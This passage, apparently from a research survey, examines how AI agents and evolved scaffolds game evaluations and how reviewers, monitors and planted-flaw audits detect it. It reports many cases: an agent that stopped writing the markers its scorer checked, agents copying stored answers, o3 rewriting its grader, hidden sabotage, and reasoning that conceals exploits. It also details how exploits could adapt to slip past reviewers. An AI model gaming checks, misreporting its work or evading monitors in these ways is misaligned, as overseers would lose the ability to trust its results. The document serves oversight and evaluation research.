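Wahi's production systems also provide a clear case of gaming through an ordinary-looking instruction. A judge model compared an agent's explanation of each contract problem with a human reviewer's. The optimizer found that the judge favoured certain standard terms, and changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified problems no more precisely than before.

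The figures come from single runs on a small set of cases, but repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump. An auditor who read the new instruction could easily have taken it for a house style, since lawyers often have good reasons to use standard terms. A separate measure of the task had not improved, which showed that the instruction was gaming.

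Sometimes an auditor cannot tell from a rule's wording whether it is legitimate or fitted to the test. For example, an optimizer might add a rule that contracts longer than a certain term break policy. The rule is legitimate knowledge if the limit comes from a published standard, but it is fitted to the test if the optimizer inferred the limit from three failing test cases that happened to exceed it. As Wahi points out, the two rules could be identical word for word, so the auditor would need to know where the limit came from.

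Other exploits don't appear in the prompt. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open files and found saved results from previous evaluations, which included the expected answers. They copied the answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. The same agent scored 68.1% once Wahi removed the files and the tools for opening them.

A mistake in the test exposed the copying. One of the 47 cases required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, yet the copying agents passed. Wahi then began deliberately adding impossible cases, which he called canaries. A perfect score now triggers an investigation, because it includes a case that no honest agent should pass. ImpossibleBench applies the same principle to a whole benchmark, though it can also be applied with a single canary in an otherwise normal test.

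A canary can reveal copied answers even if the auditor does not know how the agent got them, and it works for trained models as well as evolved prompts. It would probably have missed the vocabulary exploit, since using the terms the judge favours does not help an agent work out which full stop to flag. Passing the canary does not prove cheating either, because an agent can pass by coincidence or through a fault in the evaluator. An agent that recognised the canary could also fail it on purpose and copy the other 46 answers.

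## What human and automated reviewers catch in evolved code

The third premise is that anyone reading an exploit will recognise it as one. An experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* shows how much recognition can depend on knowing the evaluator.

The experiment targeted a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frozen model inside the coding agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using its tools. In one case it printed a complete report of six passing tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues set up a search for an agent without this fault.

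Zhang and colleagues scored each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, since an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably invent them on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for inventing no tool calls and, if it invented none, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2. To detect invented calls, the scaffold wrote special markers into its log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers. They also hid the scoring functions from it while it modified itself, because it gamed the score more often when it could read them.

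The search ran for 150 iterations. The agent at node 96 of the archive came second with 1.67, the average if two tasks score 2 and one scores 1. Its ancestors had improved the log and then begun to delete invented tool calls from the output, which was a genuine but partial fix. Node 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers that the scorer looked for. The underlying problem remained.

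Node 114's short edit changes how the code logs tool calls. The old code added three entries after each call, labelled with the markers for the tool's name, input and result. The new code adds one entry that holds the same three items under ordinary names. The comment above it reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", and a similar edit follows for the model's responses. Programmers often make this kind of change because other programs can read structured records more easily. Nothing in the new lines refers to scores or invented tool calls.

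A reviewer who saw only this edit would probably approve it as tidying. A reviewer who knew the markers were off limits would see that it broke a rule, and one who had also read the scorer would see why the score rose. The comment shows that the markers are gone, but not that the scorer depended on them. A short script that rejected any edit that deleted a protected marker would have caught this more reliably than a careful reader who did not know the rules.

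Comments like this one might also sway a reviewer who does know the rules. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. When an agent submits code for review, it explains what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to accept the stated purpose. Over months, agent-written code also shapes what reviewers consider normal. The researchers reached these conclusions by applying safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The weakness they identify is plausible, but they did not measure how often it leads to errors.

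### What mathematicians noticed

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to evolve Python programs against a scoring function that the user supplies and the system cannot edit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. Gaming was a frequent problem. One user found that a program had defined its own list type and changed what its length meant. If the score depends on how many points a list contains, such a program can report any number. Another user often thought a run was going well when it was cheating.

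The mathematicians judged a run mostly by how the score changed over time, by pictures, and by the mathematical objects the programs had constructed, such as sets of points. They rarely judged it by reading the code. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. This approach suits mathematics, where the object is often the result and a user can check it directly. A list with a false length, for example, would visibly contain too few points. A scaffold can't be checked this way, because its value depends on what the agent will do on future tasks.

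Bäuerle and colleagues also provided a critique agent, a language model that checked the setup before a run for weaknesses that had led to gaming in the past. It was good at finding common weaknesses, but other exploits still often appeared during the search. The researchers give no detection rate and acknowledge that they have limited evidence for how well such tools work.

The critique agent reviews the evaluator before any code has evolved, so the user can fix any faults it finds before a program exploits them. The mathematicians closed other loopholes by trial and error. They started a short run, watched for suspicious results, changed the scoring function and started again. Some added a second score as a cross-check, such as the best result among solutions that met all the problem's constraints.

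### Three detectors and a human check

In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, Gabor and colleagues measured several kinds of review. A language model judge read the problem and the agent's final program, but not the tests or the record of the run. They used held-out tests to find programs that passed the visible tests but failed others. A third detector flagged any change to the test files. A person then examined the flagged cases, 27 problems in all.

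The AI judges did well. Codex and Claude Code made 308 submissions, 12 of which were gaming. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and raised three false alarms, for a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On problems with sound tests, it missed no gaming. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on those problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed four gaming programs.

Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. An agent had written its program to pass that test, even though doing so violated the written specification. The judge could not see the tests, so the program may have looked like an honest mistake. A reviewer who reads node 114's edit without seeing the scorer is in much the same position.

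Held-out tests did worse. The three agents, including Gemini, submitted 14 gaming programs. Seven passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, as expected. Three failed some of the visible tests; Claude Code sometimes hardcoded a few of the answers and got the others wrong. Four passed every test. Three of Claude Code's programs that always returned the same guess passed every test because the tests included too few inputs on which the guess was wrong.

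The file-edit detector flagged only Gemini. Most of these flags were for the deletions described earlier, which did not count as gaming. Gabor and colleagues counted one edit as gaming because it removed the test script's time limit, although the submitted program was correct. The detector missed the most common exploit, hardcoding answers, because an agent can do this without touching the test files.

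The good results for the judges may overstate their accuracy. Gabor and colleagues checked only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged, so an exploit that fooled all the detectors would usually count as a clean program. They also expect short contest problems to be easier to judge than large codebases, and note that judges in the ImpossibleBench experiments were substantially less accurate on SWE-bench than on contest problems. An evolved scaffold is more like the software in SWE-bench than like a contest problem.

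### A reviewer inside the search

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tests a reviewer within a selection loop. The system, Vesper, evolves programs that pack 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. After scoring, a second agent reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper excludes flagged programs from the pool of possible parents.

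The reviewer flagged 16.6% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex when the writing agents could consult a database of earlier attempts, and 7.8% when they could not. It flagged none of the programs written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models game more. But the reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so in the runs with no flags it was judging programs written by the same model. The paper reports no human check of the verdicts, and the reviewer could have flagged legitimate programs or missed gaming.

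Exploits certainly occurred in the runs without a reviewer, where the highest recorded score was above ten billion. But the reviewer did not measurably improve the result. When the researchers ignored every score above 3, the best program scored 2.63599 both with and without a reviewer. With the smaller model, the runs with a reviewer did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the tokens that reviewing used up.

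This is surprising, since programs with enormous scores should have dominated the choice of parents when nobody removed them. But Vesper ran each condition only twice, and the best valid program may have come from a run in which exploits appeared late or not at all. The cut-off at 3 also relies on knowing roughly how good the best packing can be. It would not have removed a program that scored 2.65 by letting two circles overlap slightly. Someone would have to read the code or check the packing to catch it.

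### Reading the record of a run

A reviewer can also read a transcript, the record of what an agent did on a task. Code and transcripts reveal different exploits. When Wahi's agents copied answers from saved results, their prompts contained nothing suspicious, but a transcript would have shown them opening the files. A hardcoded table that an agent doesn't use in a given run appears only in its code.

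METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. The collection includes 103 cases in which a model gamed a task without being prompted to. In one, the agent had to make a training script run faster while keeping its result close to that of a reference model. It skipped the training and passed off the original model as the result.

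METR asked language models to pick out the gaming runs, and the best had an AUROC of 0.96. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs. That range covers both gaming and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Access to the agent's reasoning helped a good deal in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting gaming. METR suspects this is because an attempt to game a task has to appear in the agent's actions, for example in its code.

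MALT probably makes detection look easier than it is. METR found its natural examples by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having models sort the transcripts, so these examples include only gaming that these methods caught. METR also warns that the natural examples lack diversity, and does not consider success on them enough evidence that a monitor would catch real-world misbehaviour.

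A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with two of METR's original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest caught nearly all the gaming. Every auditor caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote its grading function to always return a pass. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

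Hall and Thompson also found that trying to catch more cases produced more false alarms to sort through. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of their work, gives a detection rate of about 98% for gaming and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means only two in five flags are correct.

Long runs are particularly hard to judge. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples of gaming from several collections, including MALT and TRACE, which both contain long records of agents using tools. The four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two collections than on the other four sources of open-ended tasks. Training a judge did not solve the problem in general. A judge trained on one of the benchmark's two tracks scored almost perfectly on that track but at or below chance on the other.

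Some false alarms come from agents that tried honestly and failed. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling such failures from attempted exploits. The researchers measured capability by having each model try the task itself. Gemini succeeded on nine of ten attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters on two, and one with 3 billion on none. A monitor that cannot do the task may be unable to recognize an honest attempt.

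Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one transcript at a time miss failures that show up only across several. The LiveMath shortcut could be an example. An agent that picks the option claiming a stronger result on one question may have solved the problem, but if it picks that option every time it appears and does badly on the other questions, it is probably following a rule.

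If a monitor only flags a long transcript, a person still has to read through it to find the gaming. HackBench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), therefore requires monitors to detect gaming and locate it. It uses full records of agents doing machine learning research, with labels on the individual commands used to game the score.

Automated reviewers can also accept an agent's own account too readily. In 2026 METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. Hall and Thompson recount that METR found one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

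### When most flags are wrong

When gaming is rare, false alarms can outnumber real catches, as in the earlier example with Claude Opus 5's rates. Suppose now that an archive holds 1,000 evolved agents, of which 50 game their tests. A reviewer with a detection rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 49 of the 50 gaming agents and 95 of the 950 clean ones. Only 49 of its 144 flags, about a third, are right. In general, if p is the share of agents that game, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

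share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + a(1 − p)).

In ordinary use, the rate of serious misbehaviour may be below 5%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. If 2% of the 1,000 evolved agents were gaming, the same reviewer would be right on about 20 of 118 flags, or one in six.

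In the example with 50 gaming agents, the reviewer already catches nearly all of them, so a higher detection rate would add at most one case. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would help far more, since about 49 of 59 flags would then be right. Having a second reviewer check every flag could in theory work almost as well. If the second reviewer had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on 48 gaming agents and about 10 clean ones.

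Two language models may well make the same mistakes. In *BAITBENCH*, two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. Prasad and colleagues then compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 31 runs, most of them chosen because they were difficult. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the runs with clear-cut human labels, but the human disagreed with both judges on five of those 23. Because most of the runs were hard cases, this is not a normal error rate, but it shows that agreement between two models can be a poor substitute for checking them against people.

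A developer can also get more accurate flags by sending the reviewer only the highest-scoring agents. Exploits raise scores, so gaming agents should be more common among the top scorers than in the archive as a whole. Suppose ten of the top 20 agents are gaming. The same reviewer would flag about 11 of the 20, and about ten of those flags would be correct. This would miss exploits in lower-scoring agents, but the developer is less likely to use those.

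For some purposes it hardly matters that most flags are wrong. If f is the share of all agents that the reviewer flags, the true share of gaming agents is

p = (f − a) / (d − a).

With 144 flags among 1,000 agents, a 10% false-alarm rate and a 98% detection rate, the estimated share of agents that are gaming is (0.144 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance. The estimate requires an accurate false-alarm rate. If the developer wrongly believed that rate was 12%, the estimate would fall to 2.8%.

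### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

METR found that a monitor gains little from seeing an agent's reasoning when it can already see what the agent did. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, provide evidence that reasoning alone can be a poor guide. They used reinforcement learning to train four small models on programming problems, with a test program that had three known exploits. A submission could end the test program early with a success signal, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or include a configuration file that makes failed tests appear to pass.

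Hu and colleagues confirmed an exploit only when the code contained one of the three mechanisms, the submission passed the ordinary tests, and it failed a stricter evaluator on which the mechanisms do not work. Both the code evidence and the strict failure are needed because a mechanism might never run or might accompany a correct solution, and a submission can fail the strict evaluator for unrelated reasons. The definition misses hardcoded answers, because the strict evaluator uses the same test inputs and a hardcoded table passes it too. The two Qwen models in the experiment did hardcode some answers.

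Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the reasoning accompanying each confirmed exploit acknowledged it. For the two Qwen models, the reasoning hid the exploit or presented it as legitimate about 30% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the figure was nearly 100%, mostly because the reasoning did not mention the exploit. Nobody had rewarded the models for hiding exploits. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed these exploits, while a code reviewer could have found the early exit or the configuration file.

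This supports reading an agent's code rather than its reasoning, but it does not give evolved agents an advantage over trained ones. Trained models wrote these programs, and an auditor can read the code that either kind of system produces. An exploit in an evolved agent may, however, be in the kept scaffold itself, where a reviewer can look for it before the agent starts a new task.

The form of an exploit also seems to affect how easily reviewers recognise it. Hu and colleagues gave other models five examples of passing programs that one of the trained models had written for different problems. When the examples came from a model that mainly used the configuration file, 73.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs contained a confirmed exploit, compared with 15.2% when they came from a model that mainly used the early exit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 73.0% and 28.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest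 that the configuration file resembles ordinary testing equipment that a programmer might reuse, whereas a bare exit command looks unrelated to the problem. Node 114's structured log would pass as ordinary engineering for the same reason. Copying is only indirect evidence about recognition, though, because a model may recognise an exploit and use it anyway.

### Reviews that decide what survives

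When a reviewer's verdict determines which programs stay in the archive, the reviewer becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can exploit its blind spots. This can happen even if no program is written with the reviewer in mind, because only the exploits the reviewer misses leave descendants.

A calculation by Hu and colleagues helps to show how quickly this could happen. They passed code along a chain of agents, in which each agent saw k programs by the previous agent that had passed the tests. While exploits are rare, their share among the passing programs is multiplied at each step by approximately

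R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Here θ₁ is the chance that an agent adopts the exploit when exactly one of its k examples contains it, and u₀ is the agent's success rate when none of them does. The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. It spreads more easily on hard problems, because few honest programs pass and u₀ is low.

If a reviewer rejects a share d of the exploits and a share a of the honest programs, the factor becomes R(1 − d) / (1 − a). If R is 1.5 and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of honest programs, an exploit caught 95% of the time has a factor of about 0.08 and soon disappears, but one caught 20% of the time has a factor of about 1.33 and continues to spread. Before long, almost all the remaining exploits are of the second type, so a reviewer that would have caught most exploits at the start catches only a fifth of them. An archive could make this worse, because a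 child program starts with its parent's code and so inherits any exploit in it.

In some chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the early exit on hard problems more often as the code passed from agent to agent, and the justifications for it in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. These chains had no reviewer. The code only had to pass the tests, and each agent then decided what to copy.

Hu and colleagues also tested separate verifier models, which blocked most exploits but rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more exploits through when they were told that the program had passed the ordinary tests. In a selection loop, review matters mainly for programs that have scored well, so a developer may get better verdicts by withholding the score from reviewers. Asking a model to check its own code reduced gaming for every model they tried, but most models still submitted some exploits.

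A review can also come too late to affect selection. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produces a verdict about 30 minutes after a session, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic the warning can arrive after someone has accepted the code. In a fast selection loop, a program that games its specification could have several generations of descendants by then, and removing it from the archive would leave the exploit in them.

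Developers face a related problem when they train a model using a monitor's verdict as a penalty. In research that Hu and colleagues review, Baker and colleagues (2025) and Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that penalising a model for revealing its gaming can teach it to conceal the gaming instead. Hadida and colleagues also found that this concealment can carry over to tasks outside the training.

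In selection with a frozen model, rejecting a program does not change the model that writes the next one. Any concealment builds up in the archive, where another reviewer can still read it. But many loops give the model feedback, and a model told why a reviewer rejected its program could write the next one to avoid the objection. When Hu and colleagues returned the verifiers' rejections to the agents as feedback, every verifier still reduced the share of exploits in the final submissions, and several brought it close to zero. However, the agents were revising solutions to individual problems, which gives an exploit far less opportunity to adapt than a search over many generations.

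Vesper put a reviewer inside such a search, but its experiments did not test whether the exploits that got past the reviewer became harder to spot. A developer could check this with a second reviewer whose verdicts never affect selection. If the first reviewer catches a shrinking share of the exploits that the second finds, the search is probably adapting to the first.

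## Blind audits of code with planted flaws

A reviewer who finds 12 exploits in an archive cannot tell how many others it contains, and METR's collection of naturally occurring cases has this limitation. If experimenters plant 40 flaws and an auditor finds 12 of them, they know that the auditor missed 28. Researchers plant behaviours in trained models for the same reason.

Counts of natural flaws can miss many of them. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected mismatches between scientific papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports. For 20 papers, they also checked by hand the additional mismatches that three language models reported. Including the ones they confirmed, those papers had 129 known mismatches, and no model found more than 56% of them. The total still omits any mismatch that the records and all three models missed.

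Security researchers had the same problem with tools that search programs for bugs. According to *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020), decades of work on such tools had produced surprisingly few programs with known bugs to test them on. Researchers therefore wrote software to add bugs automatically. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes one example, Bug-Injector, which takes a real program and produces copies with one known bug each. Every copy comes with an input that triggers the bug, which proves the bug is real.

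### What a sound plant requires

A planted flaw has to change the result. If it changes nothing, an auditor who ignores it has made no mistake, but the experimenters would record a miss. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which tests how well agents repair machine learning code, records how each injected change alone affects the program's score. Some changes measurably worsen the score, while others are decoys that look like bugs but have no effect.

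The flaw also has to leave the stated method intact. A codebase that openly ran a different experiment from the one in its description would test little more than whether the auditor had read both. If the experimenters rewrote the description to match the altered code, there would be no flaw to find. Language models asked to plant flaws sometimes make changes that are not real errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had two models insert errors into conference papers, then had people check 59 from each. The reviewers accepted 90% of one model's insertions and 97% of the other's as real errors. The rest only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

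Each altered codebase needs a clean twin, the same code without the planted flaw, to measure false alarms. "Clean" means only that nobody planted anything, so the twin may still contain real bugs. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that looks for methodological mistakes in scientific Python code. The tool found bugs in code from 12 of 17 published papers, and a language model then confirmed them. If an auditor reported such a bug in a clean twin, the scoring would wrongly count it as a false alarm.

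Finally, the experimenters have to run both versions of the code. Otherwise they are guessing that the flaw matters, and the accompanying records may not match the altered code. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, planted some flaws by editing both the code and the run's logs. An edited log might differ from what the altered code would have printed, and an auditor could notice the difference without understanding the flaw.

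### ASMR-Bench

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most direct test of this kind in April 2026. Its benchmark, *ASMR-Bench*, consists of nine machine learning research codebases and altered versions that still follow the stated method but produce different experimental results. The auditors were language models and people assisted by language models. They worked under time limits and with three levels of access to the material.

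No auditor did well. The best had an AUROC of 0.77, which means it would rate a clean codebase as more suspicious than an altered one in nearly a quarter of pairs.

For a rough estimate of the detection rate, suppose that the suspicion ratings of clean and altered codebases follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.77 then puts the centres of the curves about 1.04 standard deviations apart. If the auditor sets the threshold so that only 5% of clean codebases exceed it, about 27% of altered ones will, and the auditor would miss nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws in *ASMR-Bench*. The same calculation for METR's best monitor, which has an AUROC of 0.96, gives a detection rate of about 80%, at the lower end of what METR measured.

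An auditor can also suspect the right codebase for the wrong reason. Suppose the planted flaw lets test data into the training set, but the auditor rates the codebase nine out of ten for suspicion because the learning rate looks odd. This would count as a success in the AUROC, although anyone who acted on the report would change the learning rate and leave the flaw in place.

The fix rate measures how often the auditor finds the flaw itself. The auditor proposes repairs in order of confidence. The top-1 fix rate is the share of altered codebases in which the first proposal would correct the planted flaw, and the top-5 fix rate is the share in which one of the first five would. In the example, an audit that listed the learning rate first and the test data third would count only toward the top-5 rate.

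The top-1 fix rate in *ASMR-Bench* was 42%, and the top-5 rate was 53%, so four more proposals added only 11 points. In most cases where the first proposal was wrong, the next four also missed the flaw. This suggests that few of the failures came from ranking the right line slightly too low.

A longer list sometimes helps more. In *FLAWS*, where a model had to point to the passage with the error, GPT-5 found 19.2% of errors when it could list three excerpts and 39.1% when it could list ten. Xi and colleagues had discarded errors that were too easy to find, so those rates apply only to hard ones. A fix rate also leaves out the work of checking wrong proposals, and on a clean codebase all five are wrong.

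In *BuggyMLE*, a language model judges each proposed repair against a record of what every injected change does. It checks whether the repair addresses a bug with a confirmed effect, and whether it fixes the faulty logic or only bypasses it. A repair that touches only decoys fails, even if the program's score recovers. Without that rule, an agent could pass by raising the score in some other way, which would itself be a form of gaming.

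### How much access matters

Luo and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from seeing more of the work. They used projects from two AI systems that automate research, and tested for four faults, including training on test data and reporting only the most favourable results. For each fault they had 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor was a small Gemini model from 2025.

| What the auditor saw | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
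|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was barely better than chance. Adding the code and logs helped most with detecting training on test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. An auditor can settle that question from code but usually not from a finished paper. The experiment does not separate the effect of the code from that of the logs.

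This was also an easier task than a fully blind audit. The instructions named the fault and listed signs to look for, so the auditor only had to decide whether that one fault was present. The detection rate of 78.3% would probably fall if the auditor had to look for any possible fault.

### Which flaws auditors miss

In *SciCoQA*, how well models detected mismatches between a paper and its code depended heavily on the kind of mismatch. Models were best at noticing when the code left out a step that the paper described, less good when the code carried out a step differently, and worst when the code contained something important that the paper never mentioned.

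Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this to how the comparison works. A reader can treat the paper as a checklist and look for each item in the code. Finding additions that the paper doesn't describe is different, because every program contains many details that no paper would mention, and the reader has to decide which of them matter. Many exploits in evolved agents are additions of this kind. Task descriptions mention neither a table of hardcoded answers nor the legitimate caching or error handling around it.

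Auditors still need the description. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych withheld the paper and gave the models only the code, the share of real mismatches the models found fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points, or nearly half.

Auditors also raise false alarms over harmless oddities. Luo and colleagues found that, with full access, false-alarm rates ranged from 22% for training on test data to 42% for the choice of unsuitable benchmarks. Picking an easy benchmark looks suspicious but can have a good reason, so the auditor has to judge the motive from context. In *SciCoQA*, GPT-5's false reports came mainly from ambiguous wording in the papers, misreadings and wrong assumptions about what a library function does.

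Decoys such as those in *BuggyMLE* can measure this weakness directly. If an auditor flags decoys about as often as real bugs, it is reacting to strangeness. Using a clean twin without any oddities would hide the problem, because the auditor's false-alarm rate would be lower there than on ordinary, untidy code.

### Developers who were not looking for flaws

Unlike the people in *ASMR-Bench*, who knew that they were auditors, the developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) were simply trying to build something. Over 100 developers each spent about five hours on a programming task with one of four leading models, which also had a hidden task of sabotaging the code. 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

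In one condition, a monitoring program warned the developers. The sabotage succeeded less often, but 56% of them still accepted the malicious code. People can ignore a correct warning, so a detector's accuracy is an upper limit on what it achieves in practice. Warnings could also be ignored in a selection loop where a person approves changes to an agent and a monitor only advises.

### What carries over to evolved agents

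None of these rates can be applied directly to exploits that a search has found, because the way experimenters choose which flaws to plant can raise or lower the rates. In *SciCoQA*, GPT-5 did unusually well on the mismatches it had planted itself, finding 70.0% of them, the highest rate of any model. The best models found 46.7% of the real mismatches. *FLAWS* filtered out easy errors, which lowered its rates.

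Planted flaws are more reliable for comparing auditors than for estimating their catch rates on real flaws. Across the 22 models in *SciCoQA*, those that found more planted mismatches also tended to find more real ones (correlation 0.94). An experimenter could use planted exploits to choose the best auditor for an archive of evolved agents, even without knowing what share of the real exploits it would catch.

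Exploits produced by search may be easier to find than the flaws in *ASMR-Bench*. A person planting a flaw can make it subtle, whereas a search keeps whatever scores well, which may include something as blatant as the 2,900-line table in *SpecBench*. An exploit that survives selection has usually raised the score too, so auditors can use score increases to decide where to look. However, evolved code may be messier than research code prepared for publication, and auditors would have to consider many harmless oddities left over from earlier generations.

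An auditor of an evolved agent also has the parent version, and can read the lines that changed instead of the whole program. This matters because the models in *SciCoQA* found fewer mismatches when the paper and code were longer. A change from parent to child resembles a pull request, the set of edits that a programmer submits for review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests language models on 1,800 pull requests that introduced bugs that people later found and fixed. In its first five comments, the best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the code and 64.2% of those they caught only afterwards. It was less effective on large pull requests that mixed several kinds of change.

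The second figure is probably the better guide to exploits, since an exploit in an archive has already passed at least one check. But the bugs in the collection were ordinary mistakes, and it excludes bugs that nobody has found.

Comparing versions helps even when neither was derived from the other. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built TRACE, a set of 517 artificial records of coding sessions, of which 249 are clean. They scored detectors by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and averages the result over gaming and clean records. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged one record at a time, below the roughly 50% that random guessing would score on a set this evenly balanced. Its score rose to 63% when it could compare a record with others. Claude Opus 4.5, which raised no false alarms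 on single records but missed most of the gaming, improved the most. Comparison worked better when more of the other records were clean, so it could work less well in an archive where an exploit has already spread.

The paired edits that Wang and colleagues planted in real selection runs resemble evolved agents more closely than any of these. Claude Opus 5 had a false-alarm rate of 9.4% on them. At that rate, the bell-curve estimate for an auditor with *ASMR-Bench*'s best AUROC is a detection rate of about 39%, less than half of Claude Opus 5's. Much of the difference may come from the changes being short, the narrower range of flaws, or the model, which is probably stronger than those Redwood Research had in April.

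Access to the scorer should help auditors most with exploits like node 114's, where the edit looked like tidying to anyone who did not know what the scorer counted. Neither *ASMR-Bench* nor the pull-request study tested this, because their flaws do not depend on a scorer that the code was written to satisfy.

Experimenters can plant an opportunity to cheat and let the agent find it, rather than write the flaw themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) did this in 89 programming tasks, putting each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could open and logging every access. When not warned against cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. If a selection loop ran on such tasks, the search itself would have found the exploits in its archive, and experimenters could use the log to identify the agents that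 used them.

The log has a narrower scope than an audit because it misses any gaming that does not touch the folder. Roth and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. The log also counts behaviour as gaming even when the model discloses it, as in one run where Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

Audit results also depend on which kinds of opportunity to cheat are planted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which uses text-based games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. An archive seeded only with solution files would have made that model look honest.

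## Blind audits of trained weights

The fourth premise is that, with equal effort, auditors find less in trained weights than in readable text. Auditors examine weights indirectly, by running the model and studying its answers, measuring its internal activity as it answers, or searching its training data. They can study an evolved agent's answers in the same way, and can use an archive's records in much the same way as training data. So when an audit of weights succeeds, it matters which kind of evidence the auditors used.

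### Tools for auditing weights

The simplest method is to question the model about its aims or give it tasks on which it might misbehave. A model can learn to deny a hidden aim, so auditors also use indirect methods. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "What I usually leave out is", and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Developers who train a model to conceal an aim usually train its replies, so the model may reveal the aim when it writes as the user. Text completion drops the conversation format and has the model continue a fragment of ordinary text.

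Researchers call these black-box tools because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box tools use activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it, such as discussions of AI regulation. An activation oracle is a language model that describes activations in words. A probe is a simple classifier trained to sort activations, for example by whether they accompany honest or dishonest statements. Steering changes activations while the model writes, perhaps to make it more honest.

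An auditor who has the training data can search it by meaning, which finds relevant documents even if their wording differs from the query. If the auditor can change the weights, they can also train the model a little further to see whether it has been holding back an ability.

### The first auditing game

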